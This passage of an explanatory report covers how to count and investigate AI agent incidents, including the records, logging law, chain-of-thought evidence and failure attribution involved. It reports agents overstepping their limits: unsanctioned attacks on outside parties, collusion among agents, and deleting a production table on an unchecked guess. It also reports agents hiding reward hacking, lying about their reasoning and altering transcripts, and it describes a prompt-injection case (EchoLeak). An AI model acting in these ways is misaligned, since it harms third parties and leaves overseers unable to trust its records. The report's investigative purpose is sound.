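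The but-for test helps to draw this boundary by grouping agents together if some of them would have acted differently without the contact. Sharing a model or instructions is not enough, since that can make agents behave alike without affecting one another. In the Hugging Face attack, agents passed material to one another, so the roughly 700 agents that took part did not make 700 independent decisions to attack.

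Anthropic instead grouped runs by target. It counts four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 that attacked the same company, without coordinating, as one incident, so its four incidents comprise seven runs. AISI treats 19 actions in 10 runs as a single incident. Comparing incident counts would therefore rank Anthropic above AISI, even though AISI had more affected runs.

### Working through AISI's figures

The two simplest figures are the share of runs affected and the number of actions per affected run:

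10 ÷ 122 = 8.2%

19 ÷ 10 = 1.9

The average of 1.9 is a poor guide to a typical affected run. AISI stresses that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents" and came primarily from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Each affected run contains at least one action, so if one run contained nine of the 19, eight of the other nine contained only one each.

Of the 19 actions, Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Comparing the models also requires the number of runs for each, because Mythos 5 would have the same rate as GPT-5.6 Sol if AISI had run it 8.5 times as often. AISI reports 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, which leaves nine affected runs for Mythos 5. The share of runs affected was therefore about 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

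| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Share affected | Actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 | 0.16 |

The share of runs affected is about seven times as high for Mythos 5 as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of actions per affected run is nearly the same for both models (1.9 and 2), so the gap comes from how often runs went wrong.

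These rates are uncertain because there were few runs. If all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 36% for Mythos 5 and almost zero to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The five other models averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to a third. AISI's figures are therefore good reason to worry about Mythos 5 but little reason to trust the other models.

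The models may also have faced different conditions. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits. If Mythos 5 received more of these prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol, they account for part of the gap between the two models.

The denominator of a rate should also include only the runs in which the event could have happened. All of AISI's agents had internet access. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among roughly 141,000 transcripts, or 0.004%, but that total covered every transcript in which Anthropic believed internet access was possible. The two percentages therefore cannot show whose models behaved better.

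Järviniemi and colleagues later ran eight models through the same 100 simulated scenarios, which made their rates easier to compare. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1% or lower, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 made no attempts.

The count depends on where a case begins and ends. The investigators divided the behaviour into five stages, from looking into an outside party to attempting the attack. All eight models often reached the first stage, but only six ever reached the last. Opus 4.8 often ran out of context before it finished, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it is hard to say how it would act on a real network.

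### Runs that share an environment

The confidence intervals above assume that each run provides fresh information. Runs that share an environment provide less, because they also share its difficulty, its errors and anything that earlier agents have left in it. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Leslie Kish's textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965) gave them a standard correction, the design effect:

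design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs in each group. The correlation ρ measures how much more alike outcomes are within a group than between groups. It is 0 if the grouping makes no difference and 1 if all the runs in a group have the same outcome.

The formula comes from the variance of a sum. If each run's outcome has variance σ², the total for m independent runs has variance mσ². If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, each run also has covariance ρσ² with each of the m − 1 others, which adds m(m − 1)ρσ². The variance of the total is then mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], and the part in brackets is the design effect.

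Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would carry the same information. For example, suppose a reviewer has 120 runs in 10 groups of 12, and ρ is 0.5:

1 + (12 − 1) × 0.5 = 6.5

120 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 18

The 120 runs give the reviewer about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 2.5 times (the square root of 6.5) as wide as it would be if all the runs were independent. If ρ were 1, the reviewer would in effect have 10 runs, one for each group.

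Even a small correlation within groups matters if the groups are large. If AISI had split Mythos 5's 43 runs evenly between its two ranges, and ρ were only 0.1, the design effect would be about 3, and the 43 runs would provide about as much information as 14 independent runs. Two ranges are too few to estimate ρ reliably, so this example illustrates the effect and does not correct AISI's results. Comparisons between models are less affected if all the models ran on the same ranges, because a difficult range then affects each of them. Using the same ranges does not help with contact between agents, which may affect some models and not others.

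More scenarios are therefore usually better than more repeats. Järviniemi and colleagues report a rate of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 on 100 scenarios. The lowest nonzero rate possible from 100 runs is 1%, so they must have run at least some scenarios more than once. If they ran each scenario three times, the 300 runs would be worth at least 100 independent runs, however similar the repeats were. Running three scenarios 100 times each would also give 300 runs, but these could be worth as few as three independent runs.

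### Errors of level

Reviewers who count correctly can still commit the ecological fallacy by applying a group's figures to its members. The sociologist W. S. Robinson demonstrated this in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 US census. Across nine regions, those with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (a correlation of about −0.62). Across individuals, the correlation was about +0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate. The correlations had opposite signs because immigrants tended to settle in regions where the native-born population was more literate.

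Someone reading AI incident figures could make the same mistake. If developers that monitor more of their runs also report more incidents, this does not mean that monitored runs are more likely to go wrong, because those developers also discover more of what goes wrong. AISI's overall rate of 8.2% is similarly misleading for any particular model, since it is far below the rate for Mythos 5 and well above the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

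Judging Mythos 5 by its worst run would be the opposite error, reductionism, because it took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 runs. Reductionism can also make a system look safer than it is. A developer who tests agents one at a time and finds that each stays within its limits still does not know what they will do together. A lone agent has no messages from other agents to find, so such a test could not have revealed the collaboration that AISI observed.

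### What counts as one case in three collections

Public collections of incidents have to settle the same boundaries, and they do so in different ways.

| Collection | What makes one case | What the count can support |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An event of alleged harm or near harm, as an editor defines it | That a kind of harm has occurred, and in what forms |
| OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | A group of news reports about the same event | How much the press reports on such events |
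| METR's 44 agent incidents | An episode in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intention | That such conduct recurs, and how serious the known cases are |

The deletion of the customer table could enter the first collection because it did harm. It would enter the OECD's only if the press reported it, since that monitor uses software to gather news articles and group them by event. It would not belong in METR's, because the agent guessed wrongly and did not knowingly overstep its instructions.

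Cases in the AI Incident Database vary in size. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incident numbers that the database added from May to July 2026. One number covers more than 8,000 users whom the chat service Discord reportedly banned by mistake. Two delivery robots that crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart have separate numbers. The total is therefore not a count of victims or malfunctions.

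Atherton warns that the count doesn't measure frequency either. At least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and then worked backwards through the local press. Some events also happened long before they were entered, including a wrongful arrest from 2021. A chart of new entries per month would partly show what the editors had been working on.

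METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* counts incidents whether or not they caused harm, but leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Of its 44 incidents, 18 come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating in its evaluations, and included only those it considered most interesting after a quick review. It reports that 25 of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception. That proportion probably overstates how common deception is among all cases of cheating, because deceptive cases are more likely to seem interesting.

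The public cases depend on what developers choose to publish. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it releases with its models, are the source of 21 of the 24 cases, and an OpenAI blog post is the source of the other three. METR first collected the incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Google and Meta also took part in that assessment, but none of the public cases comes from them. This does not show that their agents behaved better, because the count leaves out any misconduct that developers don't publish.

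The collection supports The Decoder's conclusion that the Hugging Face attack was not a one-off, because a few dozen well-described cases are enough to show that something recurs. It is weaker evidence of what agents do not do. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs, but an agent that succeeded in this would be less likely to appear in the collection. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch. METR also had Claude Opus 4.7 assign the severity scores, which is a weakness because seven of the incidents come from that model's own system card.

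To find out how often something happens, investigators have to start with a defined set of runs or sessions and check all of them or a random sample. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* takes this approach with records of coding agents. In one collection, SWE-chat, agents severely weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions. In another, from the research organisation Transluce, the figure was 0.0% of 3,671. A developer who wants to apply either rate to its own agents first has to know which collection is closer to its users' work.

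## What the records show and what they miss

Reviewers can count and compare only the runs that somebody recorded. An agent leaves records in several places, and each kind supports findings about some units of analysis but not others.

### Kinds of record

Reviewers usually start with the transcript, because it shows the agent's steps in order. Tool logs list each call with its request and its result. Network logs list connections between computers, with times and addresses but often without the content. The system state is the condition of the affected files, databases and accounts, ideally copied before and after the incident.

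A reviewer needs records of the exact versions of the model, scaffold and system prompt, because developers can change any of them without changing the product's name. Sampling settings also matter, because a model gives each possible next piece of text a probability and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely pieces, and the seed fixes the sequence of random numbers. Permissions and approvals show what the agent could do and what a person allowed it to do. Training records cover the data, feedback and methods that produced the model.

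In the invented database case, no single party would hold all of these records. The company has the database logs, the permissions and any approvals. The firm that sells the coding agent has the scaffold's logs, and the model's developer has the training records and perhaps the only full copy of the reasoning. The company could therefore identify the credentials used to delete its table without being able to explain the guess that led to the deletion.

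| Unit of analysis | Records it needs | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence of reasoning | The unedited chain of thought, and the context at that step | The developer shows outsiders only a summary |
| An action | The tool log, the affected system's own log, and the permissions at that moment | The tool log holds the request but not the effect |
| A run | The whole transcript, the context at every step, and sub-agents' transcripts | A summary replaced the earlier text |
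| A group of interacting agents | Every agent's transcript, shared files and messages, and network logs | Clocks disagree, or one agent's records are missing |
| The model's disposition | The model version, system prompt and sampling settings, and records of many runs | The developer has withdrawn that version |
| The training process | Training data, feedback, methods, and earlier versions of the model | Only the developer has them |
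| The deployed system | Scaffold code, settings, tool versions, permissions and safeguards | Engineers changed the settings after the incident |
| The organisation | Policies, approvals, risk assessments, earlier warnings and interviews | Nobody wrote the decision down |

Records of settings also have to show what the settings were at the time of the incident. Engineers may narrow an agent's permissions within hours, so a reviewer who looks a week later may find credentials that could not have deleted the table.

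### A framework that links causes to records

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups and list the information that would test each one. They adapted the approach from research on human error in aviation and other industries.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They are the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold. For example, an update on 25 April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI hypothesised that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together caused the flattery. A record of any one change would not have revealed this combined effect.

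Contextual factors belong to a particular task or environment, and fall under three headings:

- **Task definition:** the request is vague, conflicts with other instructions, or comes with too little time or money.
- **Tools:** a tool is unavailable or faulty, or gives the agent more access than the task needs.
- **Information:** the agent can't reach what it needs, or reads something false. It may also meet a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker has planted so that the model will follow it as an instruction.

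Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes, and they arise from the other two groups. The framework divides them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. For example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website may overlook existing code (observation) or fail to realise that subscriptions need repeat billing (understanding). It may build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action execution). The categories describe visible flaws in behaviour and do not depend on the system having a human-like mind.

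In the database case, the shortened output is a system factor and the broad credentials are a contextual one. The guess at step 37 is an error of understanding because the agent drew a conclusion from too little information.

The framework then matches information to the three groups:

| Information | What it helps to test |
|---|---|
| User prompts, outside content, and details of the tools | Contextual factors |
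| Scaffold logs, system documentation, change logs, and artefacts such as code | System factors |
| Reasoning, responses and actions, and log details such as times and identifiers | All three groups |
| Settings such as version, temperature and seed, and access to the model | All three, mainly by running the system again |

This matching is too narrow because it does not list outside content as a test for cognitive errors. A reviewer can't tell whether an agent overlooked something without knowing what content reached it.

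Much of this information is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what an incident report should contain from what developers and deployers should keep for investigators who ask.

| Category | Include in the report | Retain for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with times and identifiers |
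| System | Links to public documentation, the exact version, and settings that are not sensitive | Training methods and data, evaluation results, and logs of changes to the model and scaffold |
| Tools | Name, version, functions, instructions and access requirements | Calls attempted, information returned, errors, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

For severe incidents, they also want developers to give investigators secure access to the same model version and the scaffold's code.

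EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but the public notices did not establish why Copilot had complied. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request, which would be an error of understanding, or it may have identified the text as malicious and obeyed anyway, which would be an error of decision-making. Copilot's reasoning text might show which error occurred.

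The framework has no group for management decisions, although one of the aviation schemes that inspired it has a level for organisational influences. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, adopts the three groups and adds a separate examination of the organisation. This would cover, for instance, whether the deployer ignored warnings from tests before launch.

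### The stored conversation and the model's context

A transcript can be complete and still differ from what the model received. Suppose that the table lookup at step 14 returns 600 lines, with the label "production" on line 480. The error could then develop as follows:

1. The scaffold writes all 600 lines to the transcript.
2. To save space, it passes only the first 200 lines to the model.
3. At step 37, the model guesses that it is working on the staging copy.
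4. A reviewer reads the transcript, finds the label on line 480, and concludes that the model overlooked it.

Suppose a scaffold stores the full output of a database query but passes only 200 lines of it to the model, and a label is lost in the cut. A reviewer who sees the label in the record and concludes that the model overlooked it has mistaken a fault in the scaffold for an error of observation. If the scaffold instead stores only the 200 lines, the reviewer can see that the model had no label but not whether the database supplied one.

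Scaffolds may also insert reminders, saved memories or retrieved documents that never appear in the conversation a user sees. Some remove the chain of thought from earlier steps, so the model at step 41 no longer had the sentence it wrote at step 37. After a compaction, the reviewer needs the summary to explain later steps and the original text to see what the summary left out.

The remedy is to save the exact input to every model call. If developers log each component separately, as Ezell and colleagues recommend, a reviewer can compare what the tool returned with what the model received.

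An agent's reasoning is often the hardest part of the record to obtain. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it withheld the raw chain of thought and gave users a summary. A summary can leave out words the reviewer needs. For example, it might turn "This is probably staging" into "identified the environment", which hides the fact that the agent was guessing. An outside reviewer should therefore establish whether the stored reasoning is the original text, a summary or an extract before quoting it.

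### Requests, effects and clocks

A tool log records what the agent asked for, which may differ from what happened. A database might carry out a deletion but lose the connection before confirming it, so the agent's log contains only a timeout error. A single call can also start a script that makes thousands of changes, none of which appears in the agent's log.

The harm occurs in files, stored memory, payments and messages, so *AgentCanary*, the security test by Li and colleagues, records events in the computer system as well as the agent's own steps. Sometimes even both kinds of record are not enough. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent, where screenshots of one session may not show that the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier one.

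To combine logs from several computers, the reviewer also has to put their entries in order, and timestamps can give the wrong order when the computers' clocks disagree. Suppose the database's clock is five seconds behind the scaffold's, and the table is lost two seconds after the agent requests its deletion. If the scaffold's log places the request at 14:03:10, the database's log will place the loss at 14:03:07. The timestamps would then seem to clear the agent, because they put the loss before the request.

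If each clock may be wrong by up to three seconds, times less than six seconds apart can't settle the order of two events. In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how to establish an order without relying on clocks. One event comes before another in three cases:

- Both happened in the same process, and the first happened earlier there.
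- The first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt.
- A chain of such links leads from the first to the second.

If the database's log includes the identifier of the agent's request, the second rule places the request before the deletion, whatever the clocks show. The same method helps with groups of agents. A message can't have influenced what an agent did before reading it, so the reviewer needs to know when each agent opened the message as well as when it was sent. If no chain connects two events, the message records alone don't show which came first.

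### Records that expire or change

Many records disappear before anyone knows they matter. As of May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing unless the law required it. If Anthropic had kept the transcripts of its January 2026 incident for only 30 days, it would have deleted them long before it discovered the incident.

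Retention periods are short partly for good reason, since logs contain personal data and cost money to store. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that a developer can extend once an investigation begins, and longer periods for risky settings, such as those where agents make purchases from users' accounts. This helps with foreseeable risks, but not with an incident in an ordinary setting that nobody notices before the default period ends.

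Some evidence is outside the control of both developer and deployer. Trout and colleagues point out that an agent may follow an instruction on someone else's web page, and that the page may since have changed or disappeared. The network log then shows which address the agent visited but not what it read there. A scaffold that saves a copy of each page avoids this problem.

People and agents can also alter records. Someone may remove a customer's name for privacy, an engineer may tidy a log, or an agent with wide permissions may edit the file where the scaffold stores its transcript. Some of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were missing or altered.

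A common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. Each log entry receives a hash that also depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two, and H is the function that computes the hash. Altering entry 37 changes its hash and every later one. If an outside party holds a copy of the final hash, the mismatch will reveal the change. Without that copy, an agent that controls the whole log could recompute the chain. The method also can't show that an entry was true when the scaffold wrote it, or that the scaffold wrote an entry for every event.

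### Checks that nobody ran

In the database case, the most important fact about the run may be that the agent never checked which copy it was using. The reviewer has to infer this from the lack of a query in the log, and the strength of that inference depends on how complete the log is.

If the database logs 99% of queries, a missing entry is 100 times as likely when nobody ran the check as when somebody did (1 ÷ 0.01). If it logs only half of them, a missing entry is twice as likely (1 ÷ 0.5). Before reporting that something did not happen, a reviewer should therefore find out what the system was set up to record, for example by running a similar query and seeing whether it appears in the log.

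Reviewers need a standard from outside the log to decide which omissions matter, because countless things fail to happen in every run. The standard could be a written procedure, the agent's instructions or normal practice at similar firms. Records of human approvals also need careful interpretation. A log may show that an employee clicked "approve" two seconds after a request appeared. That establishes that the employee gave permission, but not that the employee read the command.

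### The chain of thought as evidence

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Researchers usually test this by changing something in the prompt, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the reasoning mentions what they changed.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning problem. In one condition, the researchers rearranged the example questions so that the correct answer was always "A". In another, the user suggested an answer. When these cues pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers. Only one mentioned the cue, and the rest gave other plausible reasons.

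Those models are now old, and developers had not trained them to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on two models that had been trained to do so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the file's metadata, and a message that offered an answer obtained through unauthorised access. When the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and R1 in 39%, after a correction for chance switches. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity was not the reason for the omission.

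A second experiment in the same work is closer to an incident. The researchers trained models in six environments where a flaw in the scoring let them earn a high reward with a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

These numbers mean that silence in the reasoning is weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that a hint did or did not influence an answer, and the reasoning doesn't mention it. If the model mentions an influential hint 25% of the time and never mentions one that had no influence, the probability that the hint mattered falls only from 50% to 43%:

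0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 1) ≈ 0.43

Asking the model directly may not help. Walden (2026), in *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, extended the hint experiments by asking models to reflect on unusual content in the prompt and allowing them to use it. The models still denied relying on hints that had demonstrably affected their answers. A confession or excuse that an agent writes after an incident, like the one in the PocketOS case, is new text that the model produces from whatever its context contains at that point, not a record of the earlier process.

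However, a model can easily use a multiple-choice hint without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) used clues that models could exploit only by working through a complicated calculation, and the models almost always wrote the calculation out. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI monitor detects misbehaviour better when it reads the chain of thought as well as the actions, and that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. Most of the models tested were fairly but not perfectly transparent. Attacks that take an agent many hours resemble these tasks more than a multiple-choice question, so their transcripts probably contain more of the agent's reasoning.

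Training can make a model's recorded reasoning less reliable as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which models planned in their reasoning to cheat on tests. Heavily penalizing such reasoning could lead models to hide their intention and keep cheating. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on the content of its reasoning, because reasoning that shows no sign of misconduct is weaker evidence after such training.

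The chain of thought can still support several findings:

- **What information was present.** If the agent names the production database before deleting it, the name had reached the model. A reviewer can usually trace it to an earlier line in the context.
- **Planning before an action.** Detailed steps that appear before the agent carries them out are good evidence of a plan, even if the stated motive is wrong.
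- **An influence on later steps.** If the scaffold keeps the sentence "this is the staging copy" in the context, it can affect step 41 even if it misrepresents how the model arrived at the guess.
- **A hypothesis to test.** Kimi K2 Thinking's remarks about the amount of work, for example, gave investigators a claim that they could check by changing the workload.

A stated belief needs support from other records. The transcripts accurately recorded Anthropic's models writing that they were in a simulation, but the models had not weighed the evidence fairly.

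### Legal duties in the European Union

Regulators require airliners to carry flight recorders, but most deployers of AI agents decide for themselves what to log. The European Union's AI Act will impose logging duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, education or critical infrastructure. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amended text.

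Three articles deal with logs:

- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
- **Article 19** requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
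- **Article 26** places the same minimum on deployers for the logs that they control.

Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other systems, it mentions neither the chain of thought nor the model's exact context. A provider might therefore comply and still lack the records a reviewer needs to explain a run. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also shorter than the time Anthropic took to find its January incident. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, so evidence about a system's design may long outlast evidence about any one run.

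The logging duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed high-risk fields, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by safety legislation. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

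Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents. These are events that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There is also a final deadline, which runs from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

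| Type of incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The first report may be incomplete. Reports normally go to the national market surveillance authority. If the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, most reports go to the European Commission's AI Office instead.

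Article 73 also protects evidence. The provider has to investigate, but must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. In the database case, if the Act applied, the provider could not replace the scaffold and examine the new version without first informing the authorities. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also order companies to retain the data and documents it needs to assess compliance, but such an order can't recover logs that a company has already deleted.

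Article 73 is outside the chapter that the Omnibus delayed, so under Osborne Clarke's text, it applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Together with the exemption for systems already on the market, this suggests that few providers will have to report under Article 73 before then.

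Many agent incidents will remain outside these rules even after 2027. A coding agent that deletes a company's test data is probably not a high-risk system. The Act also exempts testing before a system reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions.

In the meantime, insurers could impose their own reporting duty. Trout and colleagues recommend that standards for AI agents specify the data investigators will need, and that insurers encourage or require a structured incident report before settling a major claim. A company that wanted such cover would have to start logging before an incident.

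## Finding the decisive step or agent by reading the record

A reviewer usually starts by reading the transcript to find where the run went wrong. Careful reading can establish the order of events and what information the agent had received by each step. It is much less reliable for identifying the one step that decided the outcome.

### From transcript to timeline

The reviewer first lists the events in order, combining the transcript with the logs of the affected systems. The reviewer then marks the decision points, which are the steps where the agent could have acted differently with the tools and permissions it had. For each one, the reviewer notes what the agent had seen by then, using the context the model received.

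Suppose that in the database case the agent also counted the table's rows at step 39, shortly before the deletion, and got 212,000.

| Step | What the agent had seen | What it did | What it could have done instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | The request to delete unused test data | Looked up the table, and received a result without the label | Ask the database directly which copy it was using |
| 37 | The shortened result | Wrote that this was the staging copy | Check before relying on the guess |
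| 39 | Its own guess, if the scaffold kept earlier reasoning | Counted 212,000 rows | Look at some of the rows |
| 41 | The guess and the row count | Deleted the table | Ask the user to confirm |

The alternatives in the last column have to be actions the agent could have taken. For example, asking the user at step 41 was not an option if the scaffold gave the agent no way to send a question during a run.

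*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises reviewers to rule out faults in the environment and the scoring before blaming an agent. If the record can't show where a failure began, they should leave the case unresolved and name the missing observation. In the database case, if the scaffold had stored only part of the database's reply, the missing observation would be the full reply.

### First error, decisive error and last chance

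After building the timeline, the reviewer can ask at which step the loss became hard to avoid. Three common ways of choosing that step give different answers here. The first error came at step 14, when the scaffold cut off the label. The last chance to prevent the loss came at step 41, when the agent could still have asked for confirmation. The decisive error is usually defined as the earliest error whose correction would have saved the table. If the agent tends to overlook such labels, restoring the label would not have saved the table, so the decisive error was the unchecked guess at step 37.

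The choice of step affects who has to act. Step 14 is a matter for the engineers who maintain the scaffold, step 37 for the model's developer, and step 41 for whoever decided that deletions need no approval.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps in one run can meet the test for a decisive error. Step 41 also meets it, because asking the user a question there could have saved the table. When several steps qualify, researchers choose the earliest by convention, which does not mean that the later errors mattered less. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) records more than the earliest error. Its reviewers gave each of 263 failures a primary label for the earliest mistake the evidence supported, and secondary labels for separate problems, such as further changes to a program that was already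 broken.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, also consider whose job it was to catch a mistake. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, they attribute the failure to the fact-checking agent, because the system could still have recovered until that point. Under this rule, an employee who approved the deletion without reading it would be responsible for the loss of the table. If the company had never asked anyone to check, the agent would be responsible.

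It is also possible to compare steps by how much each one reduced the chance of a good outcome. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the drop at step t as

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

Here hₜ is everything that has happened up to step t, and V is the probability that the agent will succeed if it continues from there. Suppose the agent had a 90% chance of clearing the test data safely before step 14, 60% after it, 15% after step 37, 15% after step 39, and 0% after step 41. The drops are then 30, 45, 0 and 15 percentage points, so the guess at step 37 accounts for half of the total loss and the missing label at step 14 for a third. These figures are invented. Estimating real ones requires reruns, because they can't be read off a transcript.

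### How well AI models find the agent and the step

Long transcripts take people many hours to read, so researchers have tested whether AI models can read them instead. The standard test is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error, defined as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the step was right in 14.2%.

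Naming the decisive step is harder than naming the agent, partly because there are more steps than agents. A random guess at the step would be right about 11% of the time in the automatically generated part of the test, where transcripts average 9 steps, and about 3% of the time in the handmade part, where they average 29.

By 2026, newer models were doing much better. The table shows some of the best results reported in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), along with results from TraceElephant, a test that Chen and colleagues built from 220 failures in three systems.

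| Test | Reader | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | Best method for each task | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, shorter transcripts, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, longer transcripts, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| TraceElephant, outputs only | An AI agent that searches the record | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full record | The same agent | 65.9% | 30.3% |

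The 2025 and 2026 results on Who&When are not strictly comparable. The percentages in Zheng and colleagues' work correspond to 63 shorter and 28 longer transcripts, about half of the original set. With so few cases, small differences between models mean little. For example, Opus 4.8 found the right step in 11 of the 28 longer transcripts, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each found it in 10.

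More complete records help as much as better models. Who&When stores what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, even a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a record. In their test, the AI reader found the decisive step in 17% of cases with outputs alone and in 30.3% with the full record. Its accuracy in naming the responsible agent improved less, probably because a reader can often infer which one it was from the agents' roles.

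Training a model specifically to trace failures also helps. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained this way that outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When. Zheng and colleagues found that small models' internal activity may contain more information than their answers. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the failing step from that activity. On the shorter transcripts, Qwen 7B named the right step at most 14% of the time when asked, but the probe found it 48% of the time. However, the probe learned from labelled examples, so it may have picked up the labellers' habits, such as where in a run they usually place the error.

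### Whether the named step made a difference

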